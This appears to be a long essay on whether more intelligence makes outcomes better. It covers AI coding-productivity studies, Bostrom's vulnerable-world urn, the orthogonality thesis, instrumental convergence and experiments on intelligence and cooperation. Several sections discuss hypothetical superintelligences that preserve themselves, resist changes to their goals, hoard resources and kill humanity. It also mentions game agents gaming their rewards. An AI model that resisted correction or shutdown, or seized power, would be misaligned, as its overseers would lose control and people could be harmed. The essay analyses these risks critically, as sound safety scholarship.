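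Even if many of the October results turn out to be wrong or less original than they seem, a machine-checked proof of an open problem is good evidence that some problems needed only more intelligence to solve. These problems are unusual, though, because each has a precise statement and a solution is just a text that someone can check. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the advisory group called publication the start of a process and said people still needed time to understand the work. So even mathematics still has a bottleneck, which has moved from finding proofs to understanding them.

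### More code, somewhat more software

Software is the best place to test whether people use what AI produces, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do. A programmer saves work in small bundles called commits, submits finished changes for review in a pull request, and then publishes a new version, called a release, for people to use.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. It covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that do a whole task alone. The table gives the estimates for developers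 using all three.

| Measure of activity | Multiple of the level before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like pilots and planes. The estimate is 0.25, which is close to 0.

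A version of the model with a single stage and equal weights shows what such a low number means. Output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code, H is the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, and the exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If both inputs start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the code raises Y to 1.21. Multiplying the code by ten raises Y to 1.26, and infinite code would leave it at 1.26 to two decimal places. Andreessen wants to drive intelligence to infinity, but in this model an infinite supply of one input adds about a quarter to output if the other stays fixed.

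Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps didn't reach even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find the good ones, but we can't yet tell which from the data.

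The study's design has limits. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, though Demirer and colleagues found only very small effects when they ran the same comparison on tools that don't use AI. The percentages are averages of each developer's percentage change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% rise, and the less active developers had the largest rises. The estimate for releases leaves out most developers because they had published none in the weeks before adoption. The study also excludes software that companies write for their own use.

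*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fills part of that gap with a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and its main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The typical pull request also got longer, so developers were not simply splitting up their work, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

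The firm didn't find enough people to check all this code. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

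He and colleagues advise treating their figures as an upper bound, because the firm did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. In its older projects the gain was only about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. Depending on the statistical method, estimates of the average gain from adopting AI ranged from about 14% to 42%, and the two lowest were not statistically significant. Returns to spending also diminished. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the firm's monthly spending per developer on its main AI tool rose about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

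Both studies suggest that useful results grow much more slowly than the machines' output, at least at first. An optimist can reply that this is temporary, because AI will also take over reviewing and releasing, and the ceiling in the model disappears once no stage depends on people. The firm had already gone some way towards that, but it did so by having people look at less of what the machines produced. Anyone who recommends the same for the whole economy needs good reason to trust the machines.

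### Solutions that nobody applies

Many problems persist even though someone already knows how to solve them, and Andreessen's example of energy is one. He writes that nuclear fission could already provide almost unlimited energy without emissions, and that people could build the plants "anytime we decide we want to". If he is right, the only thing missing since President Nixon called for a thousand nuclear plants in 1973 has been a decision to build them. More intelligence would then help mainly by changing people's minds. A superintelligence might be very good at that, but it could also use the same ability to persuade a country to do other things.

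Having a solution also does not mean that it reaches everyone. An effective measles vaccine has existed since the 1960s, yet the disease still kills tens of thousands of people a year, most of them young children in poor countries. The economist Amartya Sen argued that many people starved in the Bengal famine of 1943 because they could no longer afford food, and that a food shortage was not the main cause. Better crops would do little to relieve a famine of that kind.

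Andreessen answers that falling prices work like a pay rise for everyone who buys things. That helps people who have an income. He adds that comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading with others, guarantees high employment whatever machines can do. But the principle doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If a machine can do an hour of a clerk's work for ten cents, no employer has much reason to pay a clerk more than that. Who benefits would then depend largely on who owned the machines and how governments taxed them, and people disagree about those questions because their interests differ.

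Conflict is the hardest case for the argument. Suppose two countries are at war and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. With strengths of 3 and 2, the first country has a 60% chance. If AI makes both ten times stronger, the strengths are 30 and 20 and the first country's chance is still 60%, but the war is probably more destructive. So neither country gains when both have the AI, even though each had a good reason to want it.

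More intelligence could help prevent wars. Fighting destroys things both sides value, so there is usually some settlement both would prefer to fighting, and better forecasts of who would win might help them find it. Some experiments suggest that more intelligent people cooperate more in repeated games. But a clever negotiator can bluff better, and a country that expects AI to make its rival stronger next year has a reason to attack this year.

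Andreessen avoids some of these difficulties by limiting his boldest claim to material problems, which he says technology can always solve. That limit makes the claim more plausible, but too narrow to support the statement that intelligence makes everything better.

### Bostrom's urn

The premise that new powers help more than they harm has a good record so far. People live much longer and are much richer than they were two centuries ago, even though machine guns and nerve gas were invented in that time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom questions whether that record is a reliable guide to the future.

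Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones have mixed effects. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care. Nuclear weapons, for example, need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could release the same energy by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have banned glass, metal and batteries, and a few people willing to destroy a city would have been enough to cause a catastrophe.

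Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things nearly everyone opposes, and the world can't reliably solve problems that need all countries to cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people want mass destruction. Weapons that reward whichever state strikes first could also cause such devastation, as could technologies that tempt millions of people each to do a little damage.

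Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A good record so far is weak evidence against rare disasters. If one invention in a thousand were a black ball, the chance of finding none would be about 90% after a hundred inventions, but only 37% after a thousand. Inventing faster wouldn't make black balls more common, but if AI produced a century's inventions in a decade, people would have a tenth of the time to notice each danger and prepare for it.

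A good objection is that the urn also contains defences. AI might help to design a vaccine against an engineered virus, and stopping research early could leave people with the weapon but not the protection. How often defence wins is an open question. In biology, though, Amodei's limiting factors may hinder the defender more than the attacker. An attacker needs one virus that spreads by itself, while the defender has to test a vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them. Extra intelligence speeds up these steps less than it speeds up the vaccine's design.

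Amodei defines powerful AI the same way in his essay on risks as in his essay on benefits, so the abilities he hopes will cure diseases are the same ones he worries about.

Bostrom's remedies carry risks of their own. They include much stronger global governance and, for the worst cases, surveillance thorough enough to stop almost anyone from building a forbidden device. He acknowledges that such powers could serve a tyrant. People who fear world government more than rogue inventors may reasonably prefer to take their chances with the urn, but they would be choosing one danger over another, and their choice wouldn't show that the urn contains no black balls.

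### The cost of waiting

Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the names for what he calls a campaign against technology. He also attacks the precautionary principle, broadly the idea that people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. He says opponents of nuclear power invented the principle, and that it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. He has a point about excessive caution, but a power station accident leaves people alive to learn from it. Someone can therefore think that regulators were far too cautious about nuclear power stations and still want them to be cautious about the few technologies that might kill a large part of humanity.

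His better reply is that people will also die if we wait. He writes that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and that any slowing of AI "will cost lives". He even calls deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, so that delaying it by a year would mean 20 million more deaths. Roughly 8.2 billion people are alive today. The delay would save more of them than it lost if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 20 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who thinks the chance is 10%, and that a year of careful work would reduce it to 9%, should therefore accept the delay. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting.

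An accelerationist could answer that the chance of catastrophe is far below 10%, or that a year's delay would hardly change it. A delay might even raise it, if careful companies stopped and reckless ones carried on. These are serious replies, but they depend on how dangerous AI is and what a delay would achieve, not on how many people die each year. The 20 million figure is also probably too high, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models while companies held back stronger ones. And where a disease's cure was already waiting on clinical trials, stronger models would save few lives that year.

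## The argument that smarter minds will have better values

People who make the better-values argument expect a superintelligence to choose the right problems as well as solve them, because working out what is worth doing also takes intelligence. The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks this argument fails, but he accepts part of it in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. He grants that the skills needed for moral reasoning overlap with those needed for other kinds of reasoning, so a mind far better than ours at everything else should be better at ethics too.

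A forum post called *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* states the argument in six steps, which reduce to four:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. More intelligent minds find more truths, including moral ones.
3. A mind that grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it.
4. So a superintelligence will probably act well.

All three premises have to be true. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He remarks on how benign the universe would be if they were all true, since the laws of nature would allow matter to become intelligent and also guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent matter tried to do good.

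### Whether there are moral truths

Moral anti-realists deny the first premise. Some think moral statements express attitudes rather than describe facts, and others think all such statements are false. If either group is right, a superintelligence has no moral facts to discover.

This doesn't mean that nothing matters. Häggström doubts moral realism but says he argues about ethics almost daily. He cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who thinks that moral statements express attitudes and is as certain as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong. But on that view Blackburn's certainty comes from his attitudes, and a machine would share that certainty only if something had given it similar attitudes.

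Another objection comes from evolution. People who loved their children and punished cheats left more descendants, so natural selection would have produced these feelings whether or not moral truths existed. The feelings are therefore poor evidence that such truths exist. Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

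Realists reply that evolution also gave people a general ability to reason, which has led them to truths of no use to their ancestors, such as calculus. People have used the same ability to overrule their instincts, for example by coming to care about foreigners. The reply is fair, but the comparison with calculus is inexact. Mathematicians who disagree can usually go through a proof line by line until one of them concedes. Moral arguments start from judgements about particular cases, and evolution may have distorted those judgements.

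One commenter on the forum post suggests, as a compromise, that moral truths exist but differ between species. On this view, human morality is what living in human groups requires, and naked mole rats would have a different one. A superintelligence could learn everything about human morality and have no more reason to follow it than a person has for living like a mole rat.

### Whether intelligence finds them

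The forum post defends the second premise by arguing that intelligent minds tend to be right about the world and that, if realism is true, moral facts are part of the world.

Peter Railton, a philosopher whose 2020 essay Dung quotes, gives a more detailed defence. He suggests that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to morally relevant features of a situation depend on each other. He points to psychopaths, who have certain cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If the two kinds of learning do depend on each other, engineers couldn't easily remove moral sensitivity from a highly intelligent AI without damaging the rest of its mind. Railton claims only that the usual route to general intelligence may bring moral sensitivity with it, not that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

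The history of science offers some support for this argument. In a summary of his paper, Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazism, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence* (2013), collects counterexamples, including the Nobel laureate Philipp Lenard, who became a committed Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime programme of biological experiments on prisoners. Neither list is a fair sample, and both consist of human beings, nearly all of whom naturally feel some sympathy for others.

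Moral knowledge may need feeling as well as cleverness. If pain is bad because of how it feels, a machine that feels nothing might know which events people call bad without understanding why they are bad. A defender of the argument can answer that a doctor who has never had kidney stones still knows that they hurt and that patients want them gone, and that a machine could learn such facts from what people tell it. But the doctor has had other pains, while a machine that had never felt anything would rely entirely on human testimony. It could predict human moral judgements very accurately, but it would have no independent way to improve on them.

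Cleverness may also fail to settle moral questions because several incompatible sets of values can each be consistent. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains normally, except that he is always indifferent to what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and when the day comes he suffers as much as anyone. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes no position on this but notes that the man could be extremely good at predicting and planning. Improving those skills would help him act on his preference more efficiently. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to drop such a preference must think intelligence includes the ability to recognise good reasons, as well as to predict, plan and avoid contradictions.

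### Whether knowing is enough

David Hume thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. Knowing that a train leaves at noon sends people to the station only if they want to go somewhere. Likewise, knowing that cruelty is wrong would restrain a machine only if the machine wanted to avoid doing wrong.

Moral internalists disagree. In the strong version that Dung discusses, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily moved to do it. The usual counterexample is the amoralist, who gives excellent ethical advice but doesn't care at all about doing what is right. Some psychopaths may be like this.

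Dung points out that internalists can accept that amoralists exist and deny only that these people make real moral judgements when they use moral words. An internalist could therefore watch a superintelligence declare that killing is wrong, see it turn everyone into paperclips, and conclude that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting".

The second and third premises are hard to accept together. If grasping a moral truth includes being moved by it, the third premise is true by definition, but the second then assumes that intelligence brings moral motivation, which the argument was supposed to show. If grasping a moral truth only means being able to answer correctly, the second premise is easier to believe, but amoralists are exceptions to the third.

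The forum post allows for a weaker link, in which believing that an act is wrong gives a rational mind a motive not to do it, which other motives could outweigh. That is more plausible, but a mind that cared slightly about not killing and much more about paperclips would still kill to make paperclips.

Dung also reports a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who study what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. The argument depends on a combination of views that most specialists don't hold, though they could be wrong.

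The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to justify morality without assuming a separate moral motive. He argued that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being, and so must claim a right to them. They claim this right simply because they are an agent, so they would contradict themselves by denying it to other agents. According to Armstrong, the AI researcher A. Kornai has proposed Gewirth's principle as a starting point for AI morality.

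The difficult step is from needing freedom to claiming a right to it. A machine could want to stay switched on, and act on that, without thinking that anyone had a duty to leave it on. Even if it did contradict itself, it might not mind. Bostrom notes that an agent has no general reason to remove every inconsistency from its thinking, only those likely to stop it from getting something it wants.

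### Whether the truth would favour people

Suppose all three premises are true. Human beings would still be safe only if the true morality forbade replacing them.

Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which a superintelligence follows hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure, minus pain, across all beings that can feel. If this view is true, the superintelligence should turn all the matter it can reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the machine would kill everyone and use their atoms to make hedonium.

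Bostrom proposed a compromise for the case where people can still choose the machine's values. They could let it use almost the whole accessible universe to produce pleasure but set aside the Milky Way for humans and animals. This would give up about a hundred-billionth of the total, since about a hundred billion other galaxies would remain. But a machine strictly bound to maximise pleasure would have to use the Milky Way too.

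Other moral theories, such as one on which killing an innocent person is always wrong, would protect people much better. Nobody knows which theory a superintelligence would find to be true. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) think some arguments, such as evolutionary ones, favour the view that "the extinction of humanity is ethically the best solution". They don't advocate this view, and add that extinction might not involve harming anyone.

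Dung suggests that if human extinction really were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it, and some defenders of the better-values argument agree. Their position is consistent, but few people who hear that AI will turn out fine would take that to include human extinction. Anyone confident that the true morality protects people is assuming that present human judgement is roughly right. If it is badly wrong, as another commenter on the forum post notes, the true morality could be almost anything.

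### The orthogonality thesis

The main rival to the better-values argument is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012. It holds that an agent could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. The name comes from his image of intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, which are orthogonal, or at right angles. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. One of his examples is a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

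Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Hume's view of motivation would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them. It might also become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs, or have a mind so alien that it contained nothing quite like a belief or a desire.

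Armstrong defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He starts with AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence and pursues whatever reward it is given. AIXI can't exist, but Armstrong imagines asking something like it to design a machine that can exist and has the same goal. If the design succeeds, a real machine with that goal is possible.

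Armstrong supposes that a truthful and powerful being offers humanity great rewards for designing an efficient machine with a particular goal, and threatens to destroy everyone if they fail. The being promises that nobody will ever run the machine, so building it raises no moral objection. People have a million years and vast resources. Someone who rejects Armstrong's version of the thesis must therefore hold that, for at least one goal, people would still fail, and that no training or evolution could succeed either.

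It is hard to believe that a highly intelligent machine could have a goal like counting sand. Someone could decline to call such a machine intelligent, but it would be just as effective.

### Possible and likely

These arguments establish at most a weak form of the thesis, that superintelligences with bad goals are possible. A much stronger form is that intelligence barely affects which goals a mind is likely to have. Armstrong's wording makes the two easy to confuse, because he also says that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals, which could mean either that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible or that no goal is much likelier than another.

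Suppose engineers could build a thousand different superintelligences, of which 990 would be kind and ten murderous. The weak form would be true, since murderous ones are possible, but an engineer who picked a design at random would get a kind one 99% of the time. The weak form therefore rules out a guarantee of good values but not a strong tendency towards them. The forum post claims only a tendency, and its author accepts that the six steps don't work against the weak form.

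It is just as mistaken to argue that AI will almost certainly be hostile because most possible goals leave no room for people. Engineers try to build machines that customers want, rather than choosing goals at random, and they train many of them on human writing. These are good reasons to expect AI's goals to be closer to human ones than random goals would be. But the good result would then come from the engineers' steering, which the techno-futurist claim treats as unnecessary.

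Reinforcement learning, in which engineers reward a system for certain results and adjust the system until it earns more reward, provides some evidence about the strong form. Dung observes that engineers can train systems to excel at earning almost any reward, including pointless ones. For example, video-game systems have learned to move in circles forever because this collected points. He leaves open whether the same will hold for a superintelligence's very broad abilities. A system may need a varied and sensible set of rewards to learn about the world at all, which might limit the goals it ends up with.

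The argument also grows weaker with each uncertain step. Suppose someone thinks there is a 65% chance that moral truths exist, an 80% chance that a superintelligence would then find them, a 50% chance that it would then act on them, and a 70% chance that they would then favour people. The chance of all four is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 18%. The overall chance of a good outcome may be much higher, since a machine might be kind for some other reason, such as good training. But even these fairly generous figures give little reason to rely on intelligence alone.

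### Why a machine would protect its goals

Bostrom thinks even a machine whose only goal is to count sand could be very dangerous, because of what he calls instrumental convergence. Some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue them. Stephen Omohundro made a similar point in 2008 about "basic drives", tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom prefers not to call them drives because an agent can pursue these goals without feeling any urge to, just as people file tax returns only to avoid trouble.

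Staying in existence is one such goal, since a machine that no longer exists can't count anything. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources also help with most tasks. Even a modest final goal may not limit how many resources an agent wants. Bostrom imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the agent has nothing better to do and loses nothing by checking, it has no reason to stop. Humans might interfere with its plans, and their bodies and cities contain material it could use.

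These are tendencies too. Bostrom says that competition between agents of similar power would complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands, and that an agent with no easy way to gather resources might not try.

Agents also have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals. Suppose a superintelligence has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal and none if it switches. Because it hasn't switched yet, it judges both futures by the number of paperclips in them, so it keeps its goal, even if it understands that people consider ecosystems more valuable.

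An agent can sometimes serve its present goal by giving it up. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger machine will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the stronger machine will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. Agreeing leaves more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt a new final goal to make its promises believable, or drop part of a goal if storing it would take more resources than it is ever likely to be worth. The new goal need not be morally better in any of these cases.

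*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman, 2010) considers three reasons a superintelligence might treat humans well. It might cooperate because cooperation usually serves its goals, have a lasting kindly disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. The paper concludes that each is either insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately bring it about. Bostrom explains that the first is weak because an agent that cooperates only to serve its goal will stop as soon as it expects to do better by other means, and a superintelligence could eventually do without human help.

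### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think that people who warn of catastrophe use the word "intelligence" in two senses. When these people say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds and more. When they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If that is right, the argument that superintelligence threatens human survival is invalid, because its premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

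Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary machine that is superintelligent at the board game Go. People who fear such a machine expect it to think that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. To think either of these things, it must look beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't then also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. People can think this way, as when an adult lets a child win at chess. A machine that couldn't might be too narrow to take over the world.

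Häggström accepts that a superintelligence could think about whether killing is wrong, but denies that it would have to conclude that killing is wrong. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If the machine uses "bad" to mean "leads to fewer wins at Go", then "killing everyone is bad" is also false in that sense when killing everyone doesn't affect its wins. Unless there are moral truths that motivate anyone who knows them, the machine would not be overlooking anything. Dung similarly answers that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from the ability to reason about goals.

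The charge of ambiguity therefore fails. The warning holds even if a machine can reflect on its goals, as long as reflection needn't make it kind. Müller and Cannon are right, though, that people revise their goals after thinking about them, and their opponents need to explain why a machine would be different. Dung suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which people don't reason themselves out of. This fits badly with the fact that some people starve themselves for a cause. Häggström suggests that people change their goals because they are confused about what they want, whereas a superintelligence would know what it wants.

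He admits that his defence is slightly circular. He says that if a machine gave up paperclips for something worthier, making paperclips was never its final goal. This assumes that minds can have fixed final goals, which a defender of the better-values argument may deny.

### Values that change with understanding

Jessica Taylor rejects orthogonality in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), a post that develops ideas she partly credits to Nick Land, who rejects it too. She argues that minds don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. She thinks values change as a mind becomes more intelligent, but she also rejects what she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. On Bostrom's graph, values would move along a slanting line.

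One argument that smarter minds will have better values is based on consistency. Suppose a simple agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. A trader could charge it a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until it had no money left. More intelligent agents will tend to notice and remove such loops, so their preferences should be more consistent. Intelligence does affect goals in this way, but it doesn't make them better, since a mind that only wants paperclips can be perfectly consistent.

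A more surprising argument is that we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by observing its behaviour. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance of rain. Getting soaked would lower her happiness by 10 units, and carrying an umbrella would lower it by 1. Going without the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she takes it. Ben thinks the chance of rain is 50%, but he cares 0.4 times as much as Ann about what happens to him on wet days and 1.6 times as much about what happens on dry ones. His expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2 without the umbrella and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1 with it. These are the same as Ann's figures, and he will make the same choice as she does in every such case. Taylor argues that if intelligence changes beliefs, it would be odd if it changed nothing that we could equally well describe as values. She considers this argument weaker than the one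 from consistency. Someone could also object that a machine might store its goal separately from its beliefs, even if its behaviour didn't reveal this.

Taylor's best argument concerns the concepts in which people express their values. A missionary who wants to save souls and then comes to believe that there are no souls can't keep pursuing that goal. She might decide to care about people's happiness instead, or about their virtue, and her old goal doesn't determine which. A superintelligence might go through many such changes. Taylor suggests that "paperclip" is a natural concept for a mind at roughly the human level but could look arbitrary to one that saw the world in terms of much deeper physics. She knows of no satisfactory way to translate old goals into new concepts.

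Taylor also thinks that intelligent minds notice symmetries and adjust their values to fit them. Someone who learns that a perfect copy of a person would be identical to the original may come to care about both equally. She observes that people who have thought more about such questions are more likely to accept these conclusions. That could be because thinking changes their minds, or because people who already find the conclusions attractive spend more time on the subject.

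Taylor admits that none of this is rigorous. If she is right, the strong form of orthogonality is false, and it is too simple to picture a superintelligence that understands everything and still wants exactly what its makers wrote down. But this gives the better-values argument only limited support, because values that change with understanding may become stranger to people rather than kinder. Taylor thinks that the parts of a mind that don't converge could still conflict with human judgement.

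Häggström describes a similar middle ground, based on a suggestion from Armstrong. He pictures a mind's goals as moving through a space of possible goals as the mind reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the goals of different minds could settle almost anywhere, and if the Moral Realism Tall Order holds, they must all end at the same point. But there might instead be a few end points, each drawing in the minds whose goals start near it. Engineers would then need to find out which end points were good for people and give the machine starting goals that lead to one of them.

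## Evidence on whether intelligence goes with good conduct

Even a tendency for smarter minds to behave better would help the case for maximising intelligence. The weak form of the orthogonality thesis allows such a tendency, so whether it exists is an empirical question. Economists and psychologists have looked for it in people, and AI researchers have begun to look for it in their models.

### Cooperation that pays

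The human experiment most favourable to the optimists is about cooperation. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students at the University of Warwick an abstract reasoning test and, two days later, had them play games for money in separate groups of higher and lower scorers. The 792 participants included some whom the researchers sorted by personality or did not sort at all. The researchers didn't tell the players how they had formed the groups, and hardly any of those they asked afterwards had guessed.

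The main game was the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who can't communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they earn 48 points each, and if both defect, 25 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other 12. After every round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again. Otherwise each player moved to a new partner.

The two groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Over 45 minutes, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring group but stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring group.

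Intelligence might help players see that defecting can lose them points in the long run. With a 75% chance of continuing after each round, a game lasts four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperate can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points each. A player who defects at once, and whose partner then defects for the rest of the game, can expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. The defector gains 2 points in the first round but can expect to finish with 67 fewer than if both had cooperated throughout.

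Seeing this takes foresight rather than kindness, and several of the results suggest that the groups differed in foresight. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, the higher scorers cooperated about as rarely as everyone else, except in one unusual session. Mutual cooperation then earned a player only 21 points more than defecting from the start, while trusting a partner who always defected still lost the player 13 points. In two other games, where nobody could gain by breaking an agreement, both groups kept their agreements equally well. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lower scorers did worse partly because they defected more often straight after a round in which both players had cooperated, gaining the 2 points but losing their partner's trust. Higher scorers were, if anything, more likely to punish a defector. The two groups also gave similar answers when the researchers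 asked whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice.

An optimist needn't mind if people keep agreements out of foresight, since they are still good neighbours. The higher scorers also didn't use their advantage to exploit anyone. When sessions mixed higher and lower scorers, cooperation rose in both groups and their earnings converged. Players of the same ability earned about 3 points less per round in lower-scoring sessions than in mixed ones, which fits Andreessen's remark that societies with many clever people do better.

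But the players' foresight led them to cooperate because each could punish the other for defecting. A superintelligence that didn't need people would be more like a player who knows it is the last round, when defecting can't be punished later.

Knowing that one's partner is less able also seems to harm cooperation. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues gave players information about one another's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma suffered because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. In a game where both players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, higher scorers tried to force the one they liked best, at least when the two outcomes were not very unequal. In two early sessions of the first experiment, Proto and colleagues had told players their own scores and the session's average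 and seen no clear effect, so the comparison with a particular partner may be what matters. A superintelligence would presumably know from the start how it compared with people.

### Numeracy and political bias

Behaving well often requires accepting facts that one would rather not accept. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, asked whether people who are good with numbers are better at this. They showed some of their American participants the results of an invented study of a skin cream, with numbers like these:

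| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Only 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. At first glance the cream still seems to work, because the largest number is 223. Participants who scored well on a numeracy test were much more likely to notice that the people who used the cream did worse.

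Other participants saw the same numbers presented as a study of gun control. Numeracy helped as before when the right answer suited their politics, but when it didn't, the highly numerate did no better than anyone else. As a result, Democrats and Republicans who were good with numbers disagreed more than those who were bad with them. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their reasoning selectively. Someone who likes the first-glance answer accepts it, while someone who dislikes it and can do percentages goes on to find the mistake.

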